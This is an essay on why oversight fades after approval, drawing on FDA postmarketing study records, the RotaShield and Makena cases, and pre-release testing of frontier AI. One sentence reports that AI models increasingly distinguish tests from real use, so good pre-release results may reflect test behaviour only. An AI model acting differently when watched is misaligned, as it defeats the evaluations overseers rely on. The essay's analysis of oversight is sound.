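# Why review fades after approval, and what sustains it in medicine and frontier AI

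## Approval before release and oversight after it

Post-approval oversight means checking a drug, medical device, research study or AI model after it has passed the review that let it go ahead. Medicine has practised it for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, and afterwards the agency collects reports of harm and can demand further studies. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it begins, and in many cases reviews the study again while it runs. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, test those models for dangerous abilities before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated written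 policies on managing such risks.

The decision before release is an approval gate. A common and plausible complaint about such gates is that people work hard up to the decision and their attention fades afterward, although most of what can be learned about the product comes later. This pattern has exceptions. Some neglected follow-up systems have recovered, and some reviews ended because someone examined them and judged them a waste of time.

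### What the gate decides

A reviewer approves a product after judging that the benefits shown so far outweigh the risks shown so far, with some allowance for what nobody knows yet. Approval is therefore not a finding that the product is safe. In FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guidance document for drug companies, the allowance depends on the benefit. The smaller the benefit a company has demonstrated, the less risk, and the less uncertainty about risk, the agency will generally accept. A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can thus be approved with a small body of safety data. FDA also states there that no data from before approval could ever be extensive enough to reveal every safety problem.

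AI developers have usually decided for themselves whether to release a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no established mechanism in early 2026 for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a model's risks were acceptable.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

For a drug that people with a non-fatal condition will take for months or years, FDA generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 take it for six months and only 100 for a year. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* that the international guideline behind these figures gives no reason for the 300 and the 100. They also counted the people studied for 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines against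 rare diseases. An earlier count of successful British applications from 1987 to 1989 had a median of 1,480, so the typical number had risen very little in two decades.

Take a trial of 3,000 people, all of whom receive the drug, and a harm that strikes 1 user in 10,000. Each person escapes with probability 0.9999, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 0.74. The chance of seeing at least one case is what remains:

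1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

If a drug harms 1 in 10,000 people who take it, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a one in four chance of including even one case. If half of the participants get a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug and the chance drops to 14 percent. Once a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 of them should suffer the same harm.

A trial with no cases of a particular harm still puts an upper limit on the risk. Under the "rule of three" set out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, that limit is 3/n when n people take the drug, at the usual 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000, ten times the actual risk in the example. The company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. One case settles little, because most illnesses also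 occur in people who never took the drug, so researchers have to compare rates. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that if an illness affects 1 person in 5,000 and a drug doubles that rate, a trial needs nearly 118,000 people in each arm for an 80 percent chance of showing the increase.

Oversight after release worked almost as intended for RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a leading cause of severe diarrhoea. The United States licensed it in 1998. During the trials a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, but there were too few cases to establish a link. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that experts recommended watching for it anyway, and the package insert listed it as a possible adverse event. Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, vaccination was suspended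 on the strength of 15 reports to the national reporting system. Follow-up studies put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000, and RotaShield left the market in October 1999. The warning no doubt helped, because doctors knew what to look for.

Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, and it tested for intussusception before licensing. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a four-year trial of about 70,000 infants at over 500 sites in 11 countries. Even with a trial that large, the planners expected only about eight cases of intussusception among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless, and they aimed to rule out only a more than tenfold increase in risk. Testing before approval can detect a rare harm, but this is much easier when researchers already suspect it, and few products could cover the cost of such a large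 trial.

The gap is wider still for AI. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically test a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would almost surely escape a test of 1,000, but would occur about 1,000 times on a day with a billion queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to narrow the gap by forecasting. They estimated the small probability that each test query would produce a forbidden answer, then extrapolated the trend in the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse. These forecasts are useful, but they extend to at most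 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, and they assume that users will send the same sort of queries as the testers did.

### Time, new uses and altered products

FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease* lists several limits of pre-approval trials besides their small size. The trials are too short to show harms that develop slowly, and they mostly leave out children and the elderly. They also cover only the uses for which the company wants to prove a benefit, while actual use keeps changing.

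Many drug safety problems are discovered after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (a prominent warning on the label) or made the subject of a public safety communication from FDA. Only three were withdrawn. The median time to the first such event was 4.2 years, so a review that ended after four years would have missed about half of the first events. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider the discovery of new harms after approval a normal part of a drug's history.

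A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but an AI system may perform differently once people use it in a new setting or connect it to a web browser, as *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out, and nobody can test in advance every way two AI systems might interact. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track "drift", a gradual change in behaviour after release. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a good result before release may show only how a model behaves when tested.

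### Four ways for oversight to lapse

Oversight after approval can lapse in four ways.

1. Somebody abolishes the body that did the checking. A company dissolves its safety committee, for instance.
2. The body survives, but a new rule or policy formally lifts its duty.
3. The duty stays on paper and nobody does the work. A manufacturer owes a study and never starts it.
4. People do the work and nothing follows. The study arrives, it shows a problem, and the company goes on selling the product under the same label.

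Abolishing a review or changing its rules usually leaves a dated document, sometimes with a stated reason, that outsiders can judge. If a committee stops re-examining low-risk studies because it never found anything, that may be good sense. Neglected reviews are harder to see, since outsiders can spot them only if someone keeps a list of what was due. Reviews that are carried out but have no consequences may be the hardest to recognise, because they look diligent to outsiders.

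### Possible explanations

There are several possible explanations for why review fades after approval, all of them hypotheses that have yet to be tested against the cases. The simplest is that the reviewer loses leverage. Before approval, a reviewer can withhold what the applicant wants, which for a drug company is access to the entire US market. Afterwards, the reviewer has to take away something that the company already has and that patients may have come to rely on. If loss of leverage is the cause, follow-up should improve wherever the reviewer can still withhold something or impose a penalty, such as a fine.

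Deadlines could also weaken oversight after approval, even if nobody resists it. Staff must answer a new application by a set date, and the applicant is waiting to hear from them. Follow-up on an old approval has no such deadline or waiting applicant, so staff put it off. Competition may make this worse inside AI companies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that the pressure to innovate and release quickly discourages comprehensive evaluation and oversight. Oversight may also lapse because nobody keeps track of the conditions attached to an approval. The people who set them move to other jobs, and the only record left is a letter in a file.

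Reviewers may also take a lack of harm reports as evidence that a product is safe, even though it could also mean that nobody is looking. In a trial where no harm appears, researchers can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm, because they know how many people they watched. After release, that number is often unknown. AI testing has a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when testers acting as attackers find no risks, this does not show that the risks are low.

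Reviewers may also be reluctant to reopen their own decisions, out of pride or embarrassment, because a harm that emerges later can look like a mistake they made earlier. The National Academies have proposed that FDA staff who played no primary role in approving a drug should carry out its later reviews, at set intervals. That would guard against such reluctance, though the proposal is not evidence that the reluctance exists. Review may also sometimes fail because the product changes outside the review, and the reviewer keeps checking a version that nobody uses any more.

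One case can fit several of these explanations. An alternative explanation is that attention ought to fall as evidence accumulates, because a reviewer who has carefully followed a million users has less left to learn than one who has followed 3,000. A decline in effort is therefore a lapse only when effort falls faster than uncertainty.

### When nobody acts

If an approval continues until someone revokes it, the reviewer has to notice a problem, gather evidence and overcome the company's objections, and any delay favours the company. If the approval instead expires on a set date unless renewed, as an IRB's approval of some studies does, delay hurts the holder, who then has a strong reason to submit the paperwork. An expiry rule would address several of the suspected causes of fading review, since it sets a deadline for old approvals, requires someone to keep a record and lets the reviewer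 withhold renewal. Duijnhoven and colleagues discuss a related idea for drugs, "adaptive licensing", in which a drug gets its first approval on easier terms but keeps it only if continuing research supports it.

When approvals expire, renewals pile up, tired reviewers may approve them with little scrutiny, and a late form can interrupt something useful. Expiry also works only if someone can withdraw the product. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, so an expiry date would not stop people from using existing copies.

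### Signs that oversight is alive

To check whether oversight is still working, an outsider can ask whether people did the work on time, what they found, and what changed as a result. Judging timeliness takes care. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, once reviewed the follow-up studies it had asked for and found good progress, but Duijnhoven and colleagues noted that it counted starting a study as progress and did not consider how long studies took to finish.

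Findings depend on how hard people look. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 new cancer drugs that FDA had approved early, on condition that later studies confirm their benefit. Of the 13 drugs whose studies had to include safety analyses, 12 later received a safety action, most often a new warning, compared with 24 of the other 39. Looking harder may have uncovered more harm, as Mooghali and colleagues suggest, or FDA may have asked for the analyses where it already suspected trouble. The numbers are small, and we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. A lack of findings can also be informative if the search was thorough. In Merck's vaccine trial, staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, received a reminder whenever they missed a contact, and completed the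 safety follow-up for more than 99.9 percent of the infants. This thorough follow-up made it more informative that the trial found a similar risk of intussusception with the vaccine and the placebo.

The strongest evidence that oversight continues after approval is a change made in response to a finding. For drugs, FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* lists the usual changes as a revised label, a letter to health professionals and, rarely, a re-evaluation of the approval. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring after release as comparing real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analyses and identifying new risks. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* goes further and says the results must inform the requirements, training and evaluation of the next version.

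The number of incident reports shows only that people filed them. England's National Health Service set up a national reporting system in 2003 that gathered over 4 million reports, compared with roughly 1.25 million in an American aviation system that dates from 1976. Yet *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* cites long-term studies that give no good evidence of care becoming safer. According to Stein and Dunlop, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* argues that staff who see nothing come of their reports probably become less willing to file them, so the number of reports may fall too.

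## Follow-up studies of approved drugs

The follow-up studies that FDA seeks from drug companies are the best-measured case of oversight after approval. Government inspectors examined them in 1996, 2006 and 2016, and FDA must publish counts of them every year. The agency neglected this work through the 1990s and early 2000s and then caught up on most of it, although some recent figures look worse again.

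### How a study starts and ends

A follow-up study usually starts with a question that the trials before approval left open. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 lists four situations in which the agency can demand an answer:

- the drug may carry a serious risk;
- the company has put off testing the drug in children;
- FDA granted an accelerated approval, which still needs a confirmatory trial;
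- FDA relied on animal evidence of benefit, because trials in people would have been unethical or unfeasible.

A study that FDA demands on one of these grounds is called a postmarketing requirement. Otherwise FDA can only request a study, and one that the company agrees in writing to do is called a postmarketing commitment.

FDA describes the study in a letter to the company, most often the letter that approves the drug. FDA and the company agree on dates for the final protocol (the detailed plan of the study), the end of the study and the final report. Every year, around the anniversary of the approval, the company must send FDA a report on the progress of each open study, which places it in one of five categories. A study is "pending" if it has not begun and is not yet due to begin, "ongoing" if it is on or ahead of schedule, "delayed" if it is behind, "terminated" if it stopped early without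 producing a final report, and "submitted" once FDA has the final report. FDA staff then check the company's report, aiming to finish within 90 days.

Only FDA can close a study, which it does by letter. It declares the study "fulfilled" if it accepts that the final report meets the obligation. It can also declare the company "released" from the obligation if the study is no longer feasible, would no longer provide useful information, or concerns a drug whose application has been withdrawn by the company. A closed study therefore may not have been completed. A submitted study has been completed or has at least ended, but it stays open until FDA decides.

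### Tracking by memory

The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audits the department's agencies, including FDA. Its report *Postmarketing Studies of Prescription Drugs* (1996) covers the 169 drugs with new active ingredients that FDA approved from 1987 through 1993. Companies had made 385 commitments to study 90 of these drugs after approval. By August 1995 they had submitted 146 of the studies, and FDA had recorded a decision on the acceptability of only 40. The inspectors could find submission dates for 30 of the other 106, and those had gone between two and seven and a half years without a decision.

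Weak leverage over companies cannot explain these missing decisions, because the companies had already submitted the studies. FDA had no formal procedure for deciding whether a study met a commitment or for telling the company, so a reviewer could have read a study, found nothing alarming and not issued a decision.

FDA kept a central list of commitments in a word-processing file. The list was two years out of date when the inspectors did their interviews in mid-1995, and most reviewers and division directors did not know it existed. FDA had no information on the status of 31 of the 385 commitments. Reviewers relied on their own reminders or trusted themselves to remember the important studies. A few pointed out that if a reviewer left, nobody else would know which commitments a company had yet to meet.

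Most of the staff who thought the existing arrangements were good enough saw little need for formal procedures, because FDA had little power to force a company to comply in most cases. This suggests that two possible causes of fading review reinforce each other, since staff who expect to have no leverage have less reason to keep a list of the studies companies owe.

The share of new drugs with commitments to follow-up studies did not exceed 33 percent in any year of the 1970s, but it reached 70 percent in the early 1990s. FDA accepted the inspectors' recommendations and issued tracking procedures in October 1996.

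### Procedures without much effect

Congress made the detailed annual status reports compulsory in a 1997 law, and FDA introduced a new tracking database in 2001. FDA also had written procedures by the time of the next inspection, but HHS Office of Inspector General's report on it, *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), shows that little of the system worked.

Companies owed 336 status reports in the fiscal year ending September 2004. They never sent 27 of them, and another 92 contained nothing about the open commitments, so 35 percent of the reports due were missing or uninformative. In some of the 92, the company wrongly wrote that it had no open commitments. FDA staff validated 65 of the remaining 217 reports, or 30 percent, and finished only 29 of those within the 90-day goal. Five review divisions validated none. Validation did not always mean much, since reviewers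 sometimes agreed with a company that had given none of the standard status categories.

The database held 2,353 commitments for drugs approved from fiscal 1990 through 2004. Staff had entered a start date for only 132 of them and an original completion date for 484. FDA explained that commitments from before the 2001 reporting rules might never have had a schedule, and the inspectors agreed that newer entries were better. The numbering was also inconsistent. FDA numbered commitments from 1 in each approval letter, including letters approving later changes to the same drug. Some companies then renumbered the remaining commitments after finishing a study.

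These records were too incomplete to show how late the studies were. The inspectors looked at 145 commitments that FDA had declared fulfilled in fiscal 2004 and found enough dates to judge whether 18 were on time. Companies had completed three of these on time and the other 15 about five months late on average. That delay is modest, but studies with complete records may not resemble the rest, and the sample excludes every study that a company never finished.

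Staff told the inspectors that work on follow-up studies was not generally a top priority. Officials at 9 of the 14 review divisions interviewed called this a major or moderate obstacle. Managers regularly sent staff updates on upcoming goals under the user-fee law, through which companies help pay for the review of new applications, but no central report covered progress on follow-up studies. This is fairly direct evidence that deadlines for new applications crowded out work on follow-up studies. The evidence comes from interviews, and people who have fallen behind tend to blame their workload, but the inspectors' counts are consistent with what staff said.

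The HHS Office of Inspector General also reported that FDA had less leverage after approving a drug. FDA made most of its requests just before approval, when companies were eager to get to market and likely to agree. Such requests accounted for 91 percent of the 2,353 commitments. After approval, FDA had no authority to punish a company that failed to do a study it had merely agreed to. It could withdraw a drug only in limited circumstances, so in practice staff could send letters and make phone calls. Many officials said that this often got them the information they wanted. The inspectors suggested that FDA seek further powers, such as fines.

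FDA disputed the main finding, that it could not readily tell whether studies were progressing. It said that it took its obligation seriously and that it published some of the information. But it agreed to improve the database and make sure staff validated the reports. The inspectors maintained their finding for the period they had reviewed, and the state of the database makes it hard to disagree with them.

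### The 2007 law and the old backlog

Before the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) became law on September 27, 2007, FDA could usually only ask for a study of a drug's serious risks, whether known, suspected or still to be identified. The act let FDA require such studies and fine companies that failed to do them without good cause. It also required FDA, every year, to review all the follow-up studies that were open when the law passed, decide which ones to revise or drop, and report to Congress.

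FDA first had to find out where each study stood. It hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, whose staff compared the database with approval letters, company reports and internal memos. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a web page that collects its reports, the database originally listed 63 percent of the backlog as pending (not yet begun) and 14 percent as submitted (finished and waiting for FDA). The contractor found that 14 percent were pending and 36 percent were submitted.

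FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives the results of every yearly review so far. The table below shows the results of five of those reviews for the agency's drug centre, which handles most of the backlog. The total changes slightly because staff found missing entries and removed duplicates.

| Yearly review | Pending or ongoing | Delayed or terminated | Submitted, awaiting FDA | Fulfilled | Released | Status unknown | Total |
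|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 | 241 | 565 | 209 | 47 | 69 | 1,551 |
| Second | 270 | 277 | 366 | 483 | 146 | 9 | 1,551 |
| Fourth | 183 | 209 | 113 | 827 | 222 | 0 | 1,554 |
| Seventh | 98 | 81 | 30 | 1,018 | 327 | 0 | 1,554 |
| Seventeenth | 4 | 15 | 9 | 1,119 | 406 | 0 | 1,553 |

By the first review, the FDA had closed 256 of the 1,551 studies, or 17 percent. By the seventeenth, which covered data through the end of 2024, it had closed 1,525 of 1,553, or 98 percent. On its face, this is one of the clearest recoveries of a neglected follow-up system.

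The largest group at the first review was the 565 studies for which FDA had a final report but had not yet made a decision. They made up nearly half of the studies known to be open. Over the next three reviews, this group shrank by 452 while the number of fulfilled studies grew by 618. The table does not follow individual studies, but much of the early progress must have come from FDA working through reports it already had. Delayed studies took longer to clear. Their number rose between the first and second reviews and was still 199 at the fourth, compared with 225 at the first.

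Staff could not determine the status of 69 studies at the first review because 39 had insufficient documents and the other 30 were not in the database. Four more missing entries turned up at the fourth review. No reminder or overdue list could have covered these studies unless someone went back to the original letters.

The 98 percent also includes 406 releases, more than a quarter of all closures. FDA had declared 1,119 studies fulfilled, or 72 percent of the backlog. A release can be sensible if the drug has left the market or another study has answered the question. But if a company delays long enough, a useful study can become unfeasible or pointless, and FDA would count its release as a closure too. The totals do not separate sensible releases from those caused by delay.

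Some of this progress would have happened anyway, because studies finish, drugs leave the market, and a fixed list can only get shorter. There is no comparable backlog that went without yearly reviews, so it is impossible to say how much the reviews sped up the work. Still, the number of closed studies quadrupled between the first and fourth reviews, after years in which finished studies had been neglected, and that is hard to explain by the passage of time alone.

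The new power to fine companies probably did little for the backlog, because it applied to safety studies that FDA required under the new law, and most of the old studies were probably commitments that companies had agreed to. For those commitments, FDA now had a complete list, a yearly date and an obligation to account to Congress. The agency also adopted new tracking procedures in 2009, after a separate evaluation by Booz Allen Hamilton that it had commissioned in 2006, before the law. The recovery is therefore better evidence that review fades because of missing records and deadlines than that it fades because of weak leverage over companies.

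The yearly reports themselves fell behind for a while, and FDA issued the fifth, sixth and seventh all in 2015. It attributed the lateness of the fifth to "an administrative oversight" and held back the other two until it had finished auditing its data. The agency said work on the backlog continued in the meantime, and the number of closed studies did keep rising through those reviews.

A small number of old studies have remained open. At the end of 2024, more than 17 years after the law passed, the drug centre had 28, nine of which were waiting for FDA's decision. FDA's centre for biological products, such as vaccines, had closed 77 of its 83 old studies, and its figures had not changed over the last five reviews. A few of the remaining studies may stay open for good reason, because a drug approved on animal evidence for use in a public health emergency cannot be studied until the emergency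 occurs.

### The 2016 inspection

Clearing a backlog of old follow-up studies is easier than keeping track of new ones. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016) covers the 1,256 requirements FDA imposed from fiscal 2008 through 2014. FDA used its new power for 657 of them, or 52 percent.

FDA's own checking had improved a great deal. It reviewed 209 of the 239 status reports it received for fiscal 2014, or 87 percent, and met the 90-day goal for 170 of those. In 1996, inspectors had found no recorded decision for 73 percent of the studies companies had submitted. In 2014, FDA had declared 291 requirements fulfilled and had 48 final reports awaiting a decision, so only about 14 percent of these 339 studies were still waiting. The comparison is rough because the 1996 inspection covered commitments for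 new active ingredients, while the 2016 inspection left out commitments altogether, and FDA may well take more care over studies it has legally required. But the change from 73 percent to 14 percent is too large for these differences alone to explain.

The 2016 inspection also covered what happened after a study ended, and its figures show that the follow-up system is more than paperwork. FDA declared 108 requirements fulfilled in fiscal 2014, and for 58 of them, more than half, the results led it to ask the company for some action. Of the 61 requests it made, 32 were for new safety information on the label and 27 were for changes to what the label said about how well the drug works. The other two were for a further required study and a change to a drug's risk-management programme. FDA asked for nothing after the remaining 50 studies, which could mean that a suspected risk turned out not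 to be real.

Record-keeping had improved less. FDA had moved to a new tracking system, but it did not alert anyone when a status report was due or overdue, so coordinators kept their own lists by hand, much as reviewers had in 1995. Nearly a fifth of the status reports lacked the identification numbers of the studies they described. Of the 825 requirements still open, 63 had statuses last updated in fiscal 2012 or earlier. After several requests and four batches of data from FDA, the inspectors still could not confirm that they had received every report.

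FDA classed 90 of the 1,256 requirements, or 7 percent, as delayed. This figure somewhat understates the problem because the total includes studies that FDA had already closed. Of the studies still open, 11 percent were delayed and half were not yet due to start. The inspectors asked FDA to look into eight requirements that had apparently been late for four or five years. By May 2016, FDA reported that only one of the requirements they had raised was still delayed.

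FDA used its new penalties sparingly. The inspectors found 32 letters and memos about noncompliance but only one formal warning letter, which FDA sent in February 2012 after seven earlier messages over nearly two years. A year later, FDA told the company that its violations were corrected. FDA published no guidance on what counted as good cause for a delay until July 2023.

### The dispute over how to count delay

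Outside researchers were less impressed with the newer studies. According to Medical Xpress' *Improvement needed of prescription drug postmarketing studies* (2013), a summary of an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA*, more than 40 percent of follow-up studies had not yet begun in 2011. The number of delayed studies had doubled, and about one in eight studies was now behind schedule. But the analysis also found that companies had started and finished more studies than before.

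*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined the status of studies that FDA had called for in 2009 and 2010, five to six years later. According to *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017), companies had completed 54 percent of the studies, 25 percent were delayed or ongoing, and 20 percent had not started. FDA officials replied in the journal that published the study that 88 percent of requirements were progressing on schedule.

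The officials made three objections. First, Woloshin and colleagues had mixed requirements with commitments, which FDA cannot enforce in the same way. Second, their 20 percent figure combined pending studies with terminated and released ones, some of which might have begun before they ended. Third, FDA's public figures measure delay against the original timetable, even if the agency has since accepted a good reason for the delay.

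The second objection is sound, since a study that ended early did start. But the two sides were largely answering different questions. Woloshin and colleagues tracked what became of the studies from two particular years. FDA's on-schedule figure covers all requirements at one moment, including many too new for the company to have missed a deadline.

FDA's figures for September 2024 show that 70 percent of open requirements were on schedule. Of the 250 open requirements that FDA had imposed in fiscal 2024, 248 were on schedule, or 99 percent. FDA had imposed 316 requirements in fiscal 2018, of which 140 were still open, and only 65 of those were on schedule, or 46 percent. The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on how many new requirements FDA has recently issued. The 46 percent, on the other hand, makes progress look worse than it was, because it excludes studies that finished promptly.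 The fairest summary covers all 316 requirements from fiscal 2018. After six to seven years, FDA had declared 35 percent fulfilled and released companies from 20 percent, and another 24 percent were delayed. The rest were pending, ongoing or awaiting FDA's decision.

Woloshin and colleagues credited FDA with clearing much of the old backlog, setting deadlines and creating a public database. They wanted the agency to use its power to fine companies, and said they knew of no case in which it had. An FDA spokesperson confirmed to Mezher that there had been none, and said the agency first gives companies a chance to correct the problem. The possibility of a fine may have kept some companies on time, but it was probably a weak threat because FDA had not imposed one in ten years.

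### The position in fiscal 2024

At the end of September 2024, companies had 1,636 open requirements and 386 open commitments. By coincidence, the drug and biologics centres' combined backlog of studies that were open when FDAAA passed in 2007 also totalled 1,636. FDA has since closed nearly all of those studies, and the requirements open in 2024 are mostly newer.

Of the open requirements, 489 (30 percent) were off schedule, nearly all of them delayed. About a quarter of the safety studies that FDA had required under the 2007 law were off schedule, compared with 41 percent of the studies in children. The true difference is probably larger, because when FDA grants an extension for a study in children, the new date replaces the old one, whereas a safety study that misses its original date remains "delayed" even if FDA has agreed to give the company more time.

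Commitments did better than requirements, although FDA has less power to enforce them. Only 20 percent of open commitments were off schedule, and FDA had declared 69 percent of commitments from fiscal 2018 fulfilled, about twice the share for requirements from the same year. This suggests that leverage over companies is not all that matters, but the comparison is not a fair test. FDA may have reserved requirements for harder studies, and a company can decline a commitment it does not expect to meet.

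The share of open requirements on schedule fell from 81 percent in fiscal 2017 to 70 percent in fiscal 2024, according to FDA. FDA warns against inferring a trend from such figures, because new studies continually join the set and finished ones leave it. The contrast between the 2018 and 2024 requirements shows that this warning is fair. The share on schedule therefore cannot show whether follow-up is getting better or worse.

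The yearly status reports are easier to compare, since companies owe a new set each year. In fiscal 2024, FDA did not receive 101 of the 750 reports due, or 13 percent. The missing share was 12 percent for conventional drugs and 18 percent for biological products, up from 7 and 4 percent two years earlier, according to PharmTech (2024). Two years are too few to establish a trend, but when reports are missing, FDA has to classify the studies from older information. In fiscal 2004, when the rest of the system was in poor shape, companies failed to send only 8 percent of the reports due. The inspection behind that figure counted differently and also found many empty reports, so 2024 may still have been better overall, but companies had evidently not become more punctual.

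These figures take a long time to appear. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) covered the fiscal 2024 report in April 2026, when the data were almost 19 months old.

### Whether warnings came sooner

The purpose of completing follow-up studies is to find harms and act on them. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues tested whether FDA acted sooner after FDAAA took effect. They took all 560 new drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 through 2019 and looked for the first safety action on each through the end of 2024, using the same definition as Downing and colleagues. FDA had taken such an action for 130 of the products.

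Within five years of approval, FDA acted on 34 of the 164 products approved before the change in the law (21 percent) and on 57 of the 396 approved after it (14 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. In the main analysis, which adjusted for the type of product and how FDA had reviewed it, the time to the first action was 0.40 times as long after the change as before (95 percent confidence interval, 0.15 to 1.07). The data are compatible with both a very large speed-up and no change, so they do not show that the law had no effect.

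Doernberg and colleagues did find a significant difference among the 91 products on which FDA acted within five years. The median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 years after the law took effect. But this comparison leaves out every product on which FDA did not act within five years, so the median would have dropped if actions in the fourth and fifth years had become rarer, even if no warning had come sooner.

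By a rough estimate from the published quartiles, about 5 percent of the older products had a safety action within two years of approval, and about 7 percent of the newer ones had one within 1.8 years. So some actions probably did come sooner, but the gain is small, and much of the drop in the median reflects fewer late actions. Nobody knows whether late actions became rarer because the drugs were safer or because FDA missed more harms.

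Among 260 products approved after October 2013, safety actions came earlier for those with a safety study required under the 2007 law at approval. As with the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues examined, FDA may have required studies of the drugs it already worried about. Another part of the law may also explain the earlier actions. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes Doernberg and colleagues on this part, which set time limits for negotiating a label change and let FDA order the change if the company would not agree. Before 2007, a company could prolong those negotiations, and FDA had no power to end them by ordering a new label.

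## Accelerated approval and the withdrawal of Makena

Accelerated approval should give FDA more leverage over follow-up than ordinary approval does, because FDA may withdraw the approval if a later confirmatory trial fails or the company does not pursue the trial diligently. But an accelerated approval has no expiry date, so the drug stays on sale until the company gives up the approval or FDA withdraws it. Makena, a drug to prevent preterm birth, kept its approval for four years after the announcement that its confirmatory trial had failed.

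### Approval on an early sign

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Since 1992, FDA has also approved drugs for serious diseases based on an effect that researchers can measure sooner, such as tumour shrinkage, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Neither federal law nor FDA defines "reasonably likely", as the HHS Office of Inspector General noted in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). If a later confirmatory trial shows the benefit, FDA converts the approval to a regular one.

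FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. In the first ten years, 65 percent were for infectious diseases, in keeping with the original aim of speeding up HIV treatments. From 2012 through 2021, 83 percent were for cancers. Most of the evidence about confirmatory trials therefore comes from cancer drugs, and Makena, which is not a cancer drug, is an unusual case.

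### Makena's twelve years

Makena is a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone. FDA approved it on February 3, 2011, for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women in which a smaller share of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the company had to run a second trial to find out.

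FDA staff had serious doubts about approving Makena. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the application went through three rounds of review. After the first, FDA told the company to run more trials, and the company filed a formal dispute. After the second, several reviewers still opposed approval because they doubted that a confirmatory trial was feasible. The statistical reviewer came to support approval in the third, on the understanding that the confirmatory trial would address most of the remaining concerns after approval.

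The confirmatory trial had already begun in November 2009 (Brennan, 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). FDA first expected it to finish in 2016 and later allowed two more years. The trial enrolled 1,708 women, most of them in Russia and Ukraine. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that 11.0 percent of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. Before 37 weeks, the figures were 23.1 percent on Makena and 21.9 percent on placebo. Death or serious illness affected 5.4 percent of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2 percent in the placebo group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

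Makena kept its approval for 12 years and 2 months, which divide up as follows.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to October 2018 | 7 years 8 months | The confirmatory trial continued until its last study visit |
| October 2018 to March 2019 | 5 months | The company analysed the data and announced the failure |
| March 2019 to October 2020 | 1 year 7 months | FDA consulted outside advisers, reviewed the evidence and proposed withdrawal |
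| October 2020 to October 2022 | 2 years | FDA and the company prepared for a hearing |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months | FDA held the hearing and made its final decision |

The trial accounts for the first 8 years and 1 month, or two thirds of the total. Deliberation and procedure took the other 4 years and 1 month, including two and a half years for the formal withdrawal process.

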